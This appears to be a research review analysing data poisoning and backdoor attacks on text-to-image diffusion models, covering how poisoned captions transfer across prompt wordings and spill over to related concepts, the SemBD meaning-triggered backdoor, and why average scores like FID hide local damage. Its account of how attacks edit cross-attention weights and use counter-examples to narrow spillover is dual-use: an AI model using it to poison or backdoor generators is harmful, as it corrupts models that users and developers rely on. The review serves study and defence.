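The effect most likely follows the concept because the image generator receives vectors rather than words. The vectors for "a photo of a cat" and "a picture of a cat" are nearly the same, so training that changes the response to one will usually change the response to the other. Nobody seems to have traced this inside a model poisoned with Wu and colleagues' captions. The explanation rests on measurements of clean text encoders, experiments with harmless edits, and some mathematics.

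### Every prompt passes through the same weights

A cross-attention layer uses the same key and value matrices for every prompt, with no separate weights for individual sentences. Training on a poisoned caption therefore changes weights that the model also uses for every other prompt.

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this property for harmless edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method takes a pair of prompts such as "a dog" and "a green dog" and changes the matrices so that the first prompt produces roughly the keys and values of the second. For each matrix W, it finds the new matrix W′ that minimises

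Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where cᵢ is the vector of a token in the first prompt, cᵢ* is the vector of the same token in the second, and λ sets the penalty for moving far from the original weights.

They then tried related prompts that the edit had not used, such as "a puppy", "an angry dog" and "a pixel art of a dog". Over 104 edits, the new attribute appeared in 69% of the images for related prompts, up from 12% before the edit, and in 88% of the images for the edited prompt itself. The edit therefore carried over to new wordings, including some that replaced the word for the concept. Wu and colleagues' cat test never replaced that word. The edit also changed some pictures of other animals.

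Orgad and colleagues also tested whether extra templates help by applying each edit to "a photo of", "an image of" and "a picture of" the concept as well as to the bare phrase. On a validation set of eight edits, this raised the share of related images with the new attribute from 60% to 68%. With other values of λ, the gain ranged from 0.5 to about 12 points. Most of the transfer therefore occurred with just one wording. This is only an analogy for poisoning, since the method solves for the new weights directly and doesn't train on images.

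### How close are the embeddings of paraphrases?

Chen and colleagues compared 11 sentences about one scene, among them "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly" and "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard". In a clean model, the sentences lay close together in CLIP's embedding space and even closer after the value projection. Their closeness after the projection is more relevant here, because the values are what the layer adds to the image. The projection may have learned to discard differences in wording that don't affect the picture. But the comparison covers only these 11 sentences, so it doesn't show whether the projection also brings unrelated sentences closer together.

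Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that CLIP's embedding of a phrase is often close to a sum of vectors, one for each part of the phrase. They combined "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" with "place", "object" and "person". The template contributed less to the embedding than the noun did, though they show this only in a plot and don't give a number for the difference. The two templates differ only in "photo" and "picture", a much smaller edit than turning a sentence into the passive.

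The effect may follow the concept because of how CLIP is trained. Whether a caption uses "picture" or "photo" hardly helps to match it to the right image, so training puts little pressure on CLIP to distinguish the two words. There is more pressure to distinguish "oil painting", because it narrows down the image.

In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) used captions such as "A photo of a young female academic" to search a collection of images with CLIP, then changed the wording and counted how many of the top results stayed the same.

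| Change to the caption | Top 100 results in common | Top 1,000 results in common |
|---|---|---|
| "an image of" becomes "a picture of" | 89% | 93% |
| "an image of" removed | 79% | 85% |
| Synonym for one attribute, such as "young" | 70–74% | 77–81% |
| Synonyms for both attributes | 63% | 73% |
| Free paraphrase by a language model | 64% | 73% |

Changing the template mattered least, and even removing it mattered less than replacing one descriptive word. (Schlegel and colleagues also report that the rankings of the whole collection were almost uncorrelated after any rewording. That is hard to square with the overlaps, and the correlation was no better for a changed template than for a full paraphrase, so it probably says little about how close the embeddings are.)

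CLIP appears more sensitive to wording in other search experiments. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 queries against about a million video frames with seven versions of CLIP. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap among the top results, and even a full stop at the end of a query could change them. *Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* (2024) gives an example in which the original CLIP returned different sets of images for two queries that differed only by the word "was".

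These results don't rule out transfer, because searching a large collection is very sensitive to small changes in the query. If a thousand frames show a cat on a sofa about equally well, a tiny shift in the query's embedding can replace the whole top ten with other frames of cats on sofas. Poisoning can transfer as long as the new embedding is close enough to the old one to produce the same kind of picture. But the results show that paraphrases are not interchangeable inside CLIP. Tran and Rossetto also found that the results changed more when the embedding moved further, so the choice of words to replace should matter for poison too.

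### A limit on how much the attention output can change

Chen and colleagues prove that if two prompts have similar embeddings, a cross-attention layer must respond to them similarly. They measure the size of a matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let T and T′ be the text embeddings of the two prompts, with one row per token.

1. Suppose the embeddings differ by at most e, so that ‖T − T′‖ ≤ e.
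2. The keys are K = TW_K, so K − K′ = (T − T′)W_K. The norm of a product is never more than the product of the norms, which gives ‖K − K′‖ ≤ e‖W_K‖. In the same way, the values satisfy ‖V − V′‖ ≤ e‖W_V‖.
3. The layer's output is A = SV, where S = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) holds the attention weights. The difference between the two outputs splits into a part due to the values and a part due to the weights: A − A′ = S′(V − V′) + (S − S′)V.
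4. Each image region's attention weights are positive and add up to one, so each row of S′ has a norm of at most 1. With n regions, ‖S′‖ ≤ √n. The part due to the values is therefore at most √n · e‖W_V‖.
5. For the other part, assume that the queries have a norm of at most B_Q, that the text embeddings have a norm of at most B_T, and that the softmax changes by at most L times the change in its input. Then ‖S − S′‖ ≤ L · B_Q · e‖W_K‖/√d, and ‖V‖ ≤ B_T‖W_V‖.

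Adding the two parts gives

‖A − A′‖ ≤ e · (√n‖W_V‖ + (L · B_Q · B_T/√d) · ‖W_K‖‖W_V‖)

The terms in the brackets don't depend on how the two prompts differ, so halving the distance between the embeddings halves the limit on the change in output. This holds for poisoned matrices as well as clean ones. If a poisoned layer steers "a photo of a cat" towards a caricature, it must therefore steer any prompt with a sufficiently similar embedding in nearly the same way.

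Chen and colleagues don't put numbers into the bound, though, so it's unclear what counts as "sufficiently". The bound describes the worst case, and with large matrices it might allow a change big enough to turn a caricature into a normal cat. It also covers only a single layer, given the same half-finished image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers and uses all of them in every denoising step, so small differences could grow.

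The embeddings of real paraphrases are not always very close. Chen and colleagues had a language model write 100 more versions of the cat-and-butterfly sentence. Their CLIP similarity to the original set ranged from 0.65 to 0.94. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of s are √(2 − 2s) apart. If these scores are ordinary cosine similarities, the distances run from 0.35 to 0.84, while two unrelated (perpendicular) vectors would be 1.41 apart. At the larger distances, the bound probably guarantees very little.

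The bound can also be loose when words move, because it compares the embeddings row by row. Moving "in the yard" to the front of the sentence puts most words in different rows, which makes e large. But the output of the cross-attention formula doesn't depend on row order, so the true change may be small. The bound is more informative for a swap like "photo" to "picture", where every word keeps its place.

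Prompts that aren't paraphrases can also be close to the original. Chen and colleagues measured prompts about similar scenes, such as "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these prompts had an average similarity of 0.68 to the original sentences, higher than the most distant paraphrases. Sentences that left out the chase averaged 0.76. On SDXL, even unrelated prompts averaged 0.78, against 0.94 for paraphrases, so the same score can mean different things in different models.

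Shan and colleagues found the same overlap when they counted how many training images relate to each concept. They treated two words as related if their CLIP vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a threshold based on distances between synonyms. They give both "puppy" and "wolf" as words related to "dog". Closeness can therefore explain why poison attached to "a photo of a cat" also affects "a picture of a cat", but not why it would affect only cats.

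The bound is consistent with the backdoors triggered by sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues built those backdoors by retraining the text encoder, which can move the encodings of two similar sentences far apart before they reach the cross-attention layers. In that case e is large and the bound allows very different pictures.

### A toy example with two templates and two animals

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how an effect can carry over to a new template without spreading to a new concept.

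Suppose each prompt is the sum of a template vector and a concept vector, both of length 1, and every template vector is perpendicular to every concept vector. The templates "photo" and "picture" have an inner product of 0.8, and the concepts "cat" and "dog" have an inner product of 0.5, so the concepts differ more than the templates do.

Suppose one matrix turns the prompt vector into an output, and training on a poisoned example with prompt vector x pushes the output in some direction g. One training step adds a multiple of gxᵀ to the matrix. This moves the output for a query q by the same multiple of g(x · q), so every query's output moves along g in proportion to the query's inner product with the poisoned prompt.

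If x is "photo + cat", its inner product with itself is 1 + 1 = 2.0. The inner product is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 for "picture + cat", 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for "photo + dog", and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for "picture + dog". This attack transfers to the new template with 90% of its effect, but it also spills over badly to dogs, with 75% of its effect under the original template.

Now require that the output for "photo + dog" stay exactly as it was. The smallest correction is to remove from x the part it shares with "photo + dog". That part is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75 times the "photo + dog" vector, so the update now uses

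u = (photo + cat) − 0.75 · (photo + dog) = 0.25 · photo + cat − 0.75 · dog

The effect on each query is its inner product with u. For "picture + cat", this is 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.825. The table gives all four effects. Its last column shows what happens if the protected prompt is "picture + cat" instead.

| Query | No protected prompt | "photo + dog" protected | "picture + cat" protected |
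|---|---|---|---|
| photo + cat | 2.0 | 0.875 | 0.38 |
| picture + cat | 1.8 | 0.825 | 0 |
| photo + dog | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| picture + dog | 1.3 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Protecting the dog prompt removes the spillover, while the effect on the new template is still 94% as large as on the poisoned prompt. The correction in the formula for u removes most of what "photo" contributes, because the word appears in both the poisoned and protected prompts. This leaves mainly the difference between a cat and a dog.

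Protecting "picture + cat" has the opposite effect. The update then depends on what separates "photo" from "picture", and photos of dogs are affected almost as much as photos of cats. The effect on the poisoned prompt also falls from 2.0 to 0.38, so the attack would need about five times as many steps to be equally strong. In this example, tying the effect to the wording requires a counter-example and more training. This is consistent with the backdoors triggered by sentence structure, which activated too broadly until their makers added counter-examples.

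The example also gives a rough prediction for "an oil painting of a cat", which Wu and colleagues didn't test. If "oil painting" were perpendicular to "photo", the effect would be 1.0 with nothing protected and 0.625 with the dog protected, which is 50% and 71% of the effect on the poisoned prompt, respectively. These figures measure the strength of the effect, not how often the attack succeeds. A model might draw the full caricature as readily at 0.6 as at 0.9, or not draw it at all below some threshold.

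Concept-editing methods impose a similar constraint on real models. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, note that the earlier method of Orgad and colleagues penalises all changes to the weights equally, so an edit that makes doctors female might also affect teachers. Their own method adds a list of concepts to preserve. It chooses the new matrix W to minimise

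Σ_edited ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_preserved ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

where vᵢ* is the desired new output for an edited concept. The second sum plays the part of "no change on photo + dog", except that it keeps the change small and doesn't force it to zero. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that the method works for any architecture with linear projections in its cross-attention layers.

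The clean dog picture in Wu and colleagues' attack is a cruder version of the same constraint. It rewarded the model for drawing one normal dog but didn't hold the model's response to dogs in general fixed. The toy example predicts a slightly weaker effect for "a picture of a cat" than for "a photo of a cat", but the measured score was slightly higher, by an amount that could easily be chance. The real templates may be closer together than the toy example's 0.8, or the effect may have been so strong that a small loss made no visible difference.

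### Where real encoders differ from the toy example

A sum of vectors doesn't depend on word order, and CLIP's output depends on it surprisingly little. When Tran and Rossetto reduced their queries to keywords, shuffling the keywords changed the results less than removing the other words had. The toy example may therefore be a fair guide to simple rearrangements in models with a CLIP encoder. It fails when word order changes the meaning, because it would give "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same vector.

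The toy example also gives "cat" the same vector in every sentence, whereas in a real encoder neighbouring words can change a word's contribution. Trager and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a photo of a green house" and found that "house" altered the meaning of "green", presumably towards a greenhouse. When they replaced the embedding with a sum of averaged vectors for "green" and "house", "green" again referred to the colour.

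According to Trager and colleagues' analysis, embeddings are exactly additive only if the parts of the phrase are independent of each other once the image is known. This reasonably describes "photo" and "picture", since someone captioning an image of a cat would choose between the two words in much the same way as for a dog. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) followed embeddings during training and found that additive structure could emerge even when the parts did not correspond to separate tokens, but that training destroyed the structure if the parts were not independent.

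Wording that adds content can change the image a great deal. Orgad and colleagues found that "A painting of a baker" produced women in 36% of images, while "a baker in the workplace" produced them in 76%. For designers, the share of women was 76% with "A painting of a designer" and 16% with "a designer laughing". A poisoned concept might be just as sensitive to the rest of the prompt, which would fit the mixed results for backdoors in long captions.

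Much of the prompt's influence also comes from tokens other than the word for the concept. CLIP's encoder adds a marker to the end of the prompt. Each token's vector can reflect only the tokens up to that point, so the end marker's vector summarises the whole prompt. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end markers of 1,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A prompt for a blue bird, for example, might receive the end marker from "A brown chair". The images tended to match the prompt that supplied the end marker, especially in their overall shapes.

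Poison could therefore attach to the summary of "a photo of a cat" as well as to the word "cat". The difference may not matter much when only the template changes. CLIP uses the end marker's vector to represent the whole text in searches, so the large overlap between "an image of" and "a picture of" suggests that the summary barely changes. But in a long caption about a street with a cat in one corner, the summary would be mostly about the street.

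The start marker probably makes the model less sensitive to wording. Yi and colleagues found that the marker received more than 90% of the attention weight on average. Its key and value are the same for every prompt, so a large part of the attention output doesn't depend on the text.

Evidence is mixed on whether the padding tokens that fill up short prompts affect the image. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL effectively do not use them, while models whose text encoder was trained together with the image generator store meaning in them. *STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier studies in which padding was crucial to image quality and so entangled that nobody could change one concept in isolation. If poisoning retrained the text encoder, some of the effect might end up in the padding tokens, which come after the prompt and can reflect all of it, including the template.

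Newer image models depart further from the toy example. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, the text embedding stays fixed while the model generates the image. *Padding Tone* explains that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX update the text and the image together, so the text vectors in later layers already depend on the image. Chen and colleagues' bound doesn't carry over directly to these newer models because it assumes a fixed text embedding and a fixed image. A proof for them would have to follow the difference between two prompts through every layer.

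Larger text encoders could help or hinder transfer. Tran and Rossetto tested a version of CLIP whose text encoder is Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It handled paraphrases somewhat better than the others, which should help poison transfer. But it did consistently badly when they cut queries down to keywords or nouns, so poison learned from a full sentence might transfer less well to the single word "cat". A more capable encoder may also represent sentence structure more precisely, making it easier to tie an effect to one wording if the training data favored that. These are guesses based on search results, not poisoning experiments.

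## How far does the effect spread to other concepts?

Poisoning one concept also affects others, though the effect usually weakens as their text embeddings get further from that of the poisoned concept. Rewording a prompt moves its embedding a little, while asking for something unrelated moves it a lot, so transfer across wordings and spillover to other concepts differ mainly in degree. Distance doesn't fully predict the spillover, because some distant concepts are also affected, and in Wu and colleagues' attack the prompts' shared wording may have contributed to it.

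### Nightshade's effect at different distances

Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL with 100, 200 or 300 Nightshade pictures for a single concept. They measured the attack success rate for about 2,000 concepts, grouped by how far their text embeddings were from the poisoned concept's.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
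| 0 (the poisoned concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Below 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models score just under 8% on Shan and colleagues' standard test, so the 5% and 6% in the last row probably reflect ordinary mistakes rather than poison.

The threshold of 4.8 that Shan and colleagues derived from synonyms falls in the third row of the table, so replacing "dog" with a synonym will usually still produce a wrong picture. Whether "puppy" is another wording for "dog" or a different concept is partly a matter of definition, but the results in the table are similar either way. Shan and colleagues didn't place template changes on this scale. Swapping "photo" for "picture" probably moves the embedding less than replacing "dog" does, which would put it near the top of the table.

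Adding poison samples mainly strengthens the effect on other concepts. Going from 100 to 300 samples raised the success rate by 12 points for the poisoned concept, where it was already high, and by 33 points for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9. With 100 samples, using poisoned captions that also covered related concepts raised the success rate at a distance of 3 to 6 from 69% to 78%.

Attempts to remove a concept from a model show a similar pattern. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, applied six removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the edited models with 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". The original model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After removal, the models still drew the unwanted concept or a variant of it 23% to 34% of the time, and drew the things they should have kept only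 53% to 67% of the time.

Removal worked worst on variants far from the concept's original description, and it did the most harm to other concepts similar to the removed one. For example, every method that removed "bird" still let the model generate a red bird, while removing "blue couch" also left it unable to generate blue chairs. Removal differs from poisoning, but both change the model's response to one concept without precise control over how far the change spreads.

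### Related concepts that are far apart

The distance table leaves out some of Nightshade's spillover. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL, the model also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt doesn't mention fantasy. It also failed on prompts for dragons. They point out that "dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the embedding space, since one is a creature and the other a genre. Paintings in the style of Van Gogh were largely unaffected.

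Those results are sample images, but Shan and colleagues also ran a larger test with 195 artists. They poisoned an art style and asked for paintings by artists known for it, without naming the style. For example, they poisoned "cubism" and asked for "a painting by Picasso". With 200 poisoned samples, the attack's success rate ranged from 91% to 96% across four models.

The paper doesn't report how clean models score on prompts with the artists' names. Picasso painted in several styles, so a classifier might fail to find cubism in some good imitations, even from a clean model. However, the rate on SDXL rose from 77% to 99% as the number of poisoned samples went from 100 to 300, so the poison causes at least part of the effect.

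One possible explanation is that the model uses much of what it has learned about fantasy art when prompted for Michael Whelan, even though the two phrases have quite different embeddings. Another is that some of the poisoned captions, which come from real image-caption pairs, mentioned dragons or fantasy artists. Shan and colleagues don't test either explanation.

Distance alone also can't explain why changing concept A in a model might affect concept B more than changing B affects A, because the distance is the same in both directions. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) removed concepts one at a time and measured the damage to 25 others. Removing "English springer", a dog breed, damaged the other breeds and left most unrelated concepts alone. But the damage between two concepts often depended on which one was removed.

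The model also got worse at drawing "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) no matter which concept Bui and colleagues removed. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. If poisoning works the same way, it could harm a few poorly learned concepts however distant they are from the poisoned one, and this would barely change the average over 1,929 concepts in Nightshade's last row.

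### Cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes

Wu and colleagues saw wider spillover than the Nightshade table would suggest. After they poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 20 copies of the caption "a photo of a cat" and no clean pictures, the caricature also appeared in response to requests for dogs, trucks and airplanes. They attribute this to what they call conceptual similarity. To measure it for two prompts p and q, they had the clean model draw 100 pictures of each and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

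S(p, q) = (1 / (|I_p| · |I_q|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(E(i), E(j))

Here I_p and I_q are the two sets of pictures, i is a picture from I_p, j is a picture from I_q, and E is the BLIP image encoder. This measure compares pictures the clean model generates, whereas Shan and colleagues' distance compares text embeddings.

Poisoning "cat" had less effect on concepts that were less similar to cats. Dogs were the most similar and the most affected, while trucks were the least similar. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned "dog" instead.

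This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it looks, because it covers only three untargeted concepts for each poisoned one and the scores again lack a clean-model baseline. An ordinary dog presumably looks more like a cartoon of a man than an ordinary truck does, so the scores might rank in much the same order without any poison. The spillover to dogs is still clear, because they scored about as high as cats. The main evidence of spillover to trucks and airplanes is that the caricature is visible in the sample pictures.

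Wu and colleagues call the 60.49% similarity between cats and trucks fairly high, and say it explains why the poisoning affected trucks. But they don't report how similar two unrelated prompts would be. If nearly all photographs are at least 60% similar under this encoder, trucks may be about as dissimilar to cats as any concept is.

The damage went well beyond animals. For the Happy Merchant, poisoning raised the FID on everyday captions from 40.4 to 91.9. Adding more poisoned images made this much worse. In one example, the FID rose from 46.8 with five poisoned images to 160.3 with 50, while the gains on the targeted prompt tapered off. Nightshade's table shows a similar widening.

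Adding one clean picture of a dog lowered the FID from 91.9 to 49.4, removing about 83% of the increase. In the sample pictures, dogs returned to normal, and so did trucks and airplanes, which the added picture didn't show. The attack weakened only slightly, with similarity on requests for cats falling by an average of 5.39 points. Adding ten clean pictures of an unrelated concept, "cartoon automobile", didn't help, as dogs still scored 80.16%, almost as high as the 81.19% for cats.

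Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness. *DreamBooth* (2022) describes a method for teaching a model one particular subject, such as the user's own dog, from a few pictures. The model can then start drawing other dogs to look like that one, a problem called language drift. A training term that preserves the model's general concept of a dog substantially reduced this drift.

The amount of clean data may also explain why Wu and colleagues' poison affected trucks while Nightshade's effect disappeared for distant concepts. Shan and colleagues mixed Nightshade's poison with at least 50,000 ordinary image-caption pairs, so the model also trained on many normal examples of other concepts. Wu and colleagues' basic attack used no clean data.

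### Did the shared wording spread the poison?

Every poisoned caption began with "a photo of a", and so did all of Wu and colleagues' requests for dogs, trucks and airplanes. The model may therefore have linked the caricature partly to those words. Wu and colleagues don't consider this possibility, and the reasoning below is inferred from their results and others' findings about text encoders.

The effect could spread through the opening words that prompts share. Later words can't affect earlier vectors in CLIP's text encoder, a property that *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses for image editing. The vectors for "a photo of a" are therefore identical whether the next word is "cat", "dog" or "truck". If training changes how the image generator responds to those vectors, every prompt that starts the same way will be affected.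 In the earlier toy example, the shared template accounted for two-thirds of the spillover to dogs before any correction.

Several results suggest that wording wasn't the main cause in the real model:

- The ten pictures of cartoon automobiles had the same template in their captions. If the model had linked the caricature mainly to "a photo of a", ten normal pictures with those words should have weakened the link at least as much as one picture of a dog did.
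- Wu and colleagues calculated the FID from everyday captions, few of which begin with "a photo of a". It still more than doubled.
- The template was the same in every request, so on its own it can't explain why dogs were more affected than trucks. At most, it explains a part of the spillover that all the concepts had in common.

None of these points is conclusive. The model might have learned cartoon automobiles as an exception. Wu and colleagues don't report results for trucks in that test, which would have been informative because trucks resemble automobiles more than dogs do. The FID rises when pictures get worse in any way, so it doesn't show that the caricature itself appeared under other wordings.

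Research on memorisation gives another reason to doubt that the shared words matter much. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a training image almost exactly. The pictures kept most of their structure when they blanked out the vectors of the prompt's words, but lost it when they blanked out the end marker and padding instead. A caricature learned from 20 near-copies with the same caption is somewhat like a memorised image, so it too may depend mostly on the end marker's summary of the prompt, which includes the noun.

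This may not apply to the model that Wu and colleagues mainly used. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts with copies of the end marker, which gives the summary extra weight. Kim and No report that version 2.1 doesn't pad them this way. *Padding Tone* reports that Stable Diffusion 2 makes little use of padding, so the vectors for "a photo of a" may have more influence there.

Shared wording probably contributed to the spillover, but less than similarity between the concepts did. This is least clear for trucks and airplanes, where similarity to "cat" explains the spillover least well.

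### An experiment that would separate the two

A crossed experiment could settle the question by requesting every concept in every template. It would use a model poisoned only with "a photo of a cat" and ask for cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes in that template, in quite different ones, and with no template at all. The same prompts would go to the clean model. The effect for concept c and template t would then be

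E(c, t) = score from the poisoned model − score from the clean model

The subtraction would deal with the missing baseline. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Query | If spillover follows the concept | If spillover follows the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | Strong | Strong |
| "dog" | Strong | Weak or absent |
| "a photo of a truck" | Weak | Strong |
| "truck" | Weak | Weak or absent |

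Both influences could well contribute. If their effects add up, dropping the template should reduce the total effect by about the same amount for dogs as for trucks, and the size of that reduction would show how much the wording contributed.

Wu and colleagues have already tested some combinations of concept and template. They tested cats in three templates and got nearly equal scores. They also tested four concepts in one template. But the first test used a model trained with the clean dog picture and the second used models trained without it, so the results can't be combined. They report no scores for dogs, trucks or airplanes in any other template.

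Adding only "a picture of a" would not be enough, because it is too similar to the original template. In the toy example, that change removes 13% of the spillover to dogs, even though the template accounts for two-thirds of it. The experiment would also need several training runs, because results can vary more between runs than between templates. A second model, poisoned with a different template, would show whether the result depends on the words "a photo of a".

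### Damage around the picture the attacker wants

Chen and Zhu studied a different kind of spillover with a partly crossed set of prompts. They used Struppek and colleagues' Rickrolling attack to alter the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger character would produce a chosen style or object, then gave the model prompts without the trigger.

For the black-and-white style, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions such as "black and white photo" and "grayscale photo". The control prompts had the same 20 subjects with neutral descriptions such as "photo" and "close-up photo". For each prompt x, they measured how far the attack had moved the embedding:

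drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

where f is the text encoder before or after the attack. A drift of zero means that the embedding still points in the same direction.

| What the trigger produces | Average drift near the target, relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

In the black-and-white test, the controls had the same subjects as the other prompts and usually included the word "photo" too, so the extra drift must come from the description of the style. This doesn't settle the question about Wu and colleagues' attack, because a retrained text encoder may behave differently from a model that learned from poisoned captions.

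An attack may damage concepts near the one the attacker wants the model to produce, as well as those near the one the user requests. Nightshade's table measures distance from the requested concept, such as "dog" in an attack that turns dogs into cats. Chen and Zhu looked near the attacker's intended result, which would be "cat" in this example. They also made their own version of Nightshade with 100 mislabelled pictures of pets and found that it weakened the match between prompts about cats and the resulting pictures.

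More drift doesn't always mean visibly worse pictures. With the black-and-white attack, the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture fell significantly more for prompts near the target than for controls (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). The worst cases lost about 0.10, a third of a typical score. The dog attack produced no significant difference between the two groups (t = 0.21, p = 0.83).

Chen and Zhu argue that the dog attack still caused serious failures in a few prompts, but their figures hardly support this. The worst 5% of prompts near the target had losses of at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 among the controls. For the worst 1%, the controls did slightly worse. Chen and Zhu suggest that many different prompts share the same directions for style in the embedding space, which would explain why style attacks did wider damage. The damage also depends on the method of attack. When Chen and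 Zhu trained only the embedding of a new token and left the rest of the encoder alone, most prompts about black-and-white pictures were unharmed.

### Why average scores miss the damage

Chen and Zhu point out that general test sets hide local damage. If a share p of the prompts lose an average of D points and the rest lose nothing, the overall average falls by only p × D.

Nightshade reports that an attack with 200 poisoned samples succeeds 96% of the time on the poisoned concept and 79% or more on the 18 nearest others. But averaged over all 2,000 concepts, the success rate is about 6.6%, compared with 5% for the concepts furthest away. Someone who saw only the average could easily mistake that small difference for noise.

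The share of prompts can be even smaller in practice. "Fantasy" accounts for 0.04% of the dataset that Shan and colleagues examined, so a random sample of 2,000 captions would contain, on average, less than one about fantasy.

FID can be just as misleading. When Wu and colleagues poisoned a model with a meme called Porky and added the clean dog picture, its FID was 40.43, against 40.40 for the clean model. Yet the poisoned model still produced pictures resembling the meme when prompted for a cat. The score of 91.9 for the Happy Merchant shows that FID can detect widespread spillover, but a normal score doesn't rule out severe damage around one concept.

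Chen and Zhu found the damage from the black-and-white attack with only 120 prompts near the target and 120 controls, but they knew which style to test. Anyone checking an unfamiliar model would have to repeat the comparison for every concept an attacker might have chosen.

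## Can a backdoor be tied to the meaning of a whole sentence?

A backdoor can respond to the meaning of a whole sentence, at least if the attacker edits the model's weights directly. Chen and colleagues presented such an attack, SemBD, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and almost any wording of that combination works. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 100 paraphrases that were not used to create the backdoor.

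SemBD became reliable only when Chen and colleagues supplied several paraphrases, whereas Wu and colleagues' attack on "cat" worked on new templates after training on a single repeated caption. Some sentences that left out part of the scene also triggered SemBD.

### How SemBD works

The attacker describes one scene in several ways, for example "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly" and "This kitty in the yard went after a butterfly". The attacker then chooses a target text, such as "An astronaut riding a horse wearing a backpack on Mars". The attack edits the key and value projections in the cross-attention layers so that each paraphrase produces roughly the keys and values that the target text would produce in a clean model. The text encoder doesn't change.

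By itself, this edit would also affect many ordinary prompts about cats, butterflies or yards. To limit this, Chen and colleagues cut the trigger sentences into fragments that lack the full meaning, such as "A cat chased a butterfly", and penalise the edit for changing the keys and values of those fragments. This penalty serves much the same purpose as the list of preserved concepts in Gandikota and colleagues' editing method.

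### The test with 100 new paraphrases

GPT-5 wrote the test sentences. Their CLIP similarity to the trigger sentences ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, so some were quite different from anything used in the edit. In one published sample, emoji replace the words "cat" and "butterfly", and the attack still works on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

Unlike the template test by Wu and colleagues, this one includes a clean model as a baseline. When given the trigger prompts, the clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced pictures with an average CLIP score of 9.63 against the attacker's target text, while the backdoored model's pictures scored 28.16. Ordinary pictures from the clean model scored 26.44 against their own prompts, so the backdoored model followed the attacker's text about as closely as a clean model follows a user's.

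The result also held across six random seeds, with success rates between 99.8% and 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and between 99.3% and 100% on SDXL. Across five pairs of triggers and targets, the success rate averaged 99.94% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.63% on SDXL. Two of the pairs use the same trigger, a bird on a branch, so the five pairs cover only four different meanings, all of them simple, concrete scenes. The results don't show whether a trigger could depend on a number or a negation, such as a yard with no cat in it.

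### Why a few paraphrases were not enough

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with different numbers of training paraphrases, starting with one. With only a few, the success rate was low or unstable. It rose and became steadier as they added more, and levelled off near 100%.

They report success only for sentences that the edit had not used. The low rates with few paraphrases probably reflect poor transfer to new sentences, since matching one sentence to one target should be easy.

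The apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues' result for a single repeated caption may come from how much each test changed the sentence. Wu and colleagues' template test replaced only "photo" and kept "cat", while SemBD's test sentences change the word order, the verb and often the nouns too. An attack trained on one sentence might do well in both papers' tests if only one minor word changed, and badly in both if everything changed. Neither paper reports the comparison that would settle this.

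A composed meaning may also need more examples than a concept like "cat". Such a concept usually has its own word, which stays the same across templates, but no single word stands for a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. If the edit is based only on "The cat in the yard chased a butterfly", it could rely on the word order or the verb as well as the scene. With more paraphrases, those details vary and the scene is the main thing the sentences share. Nightshade's varied captions single out "dog" in a similar way.

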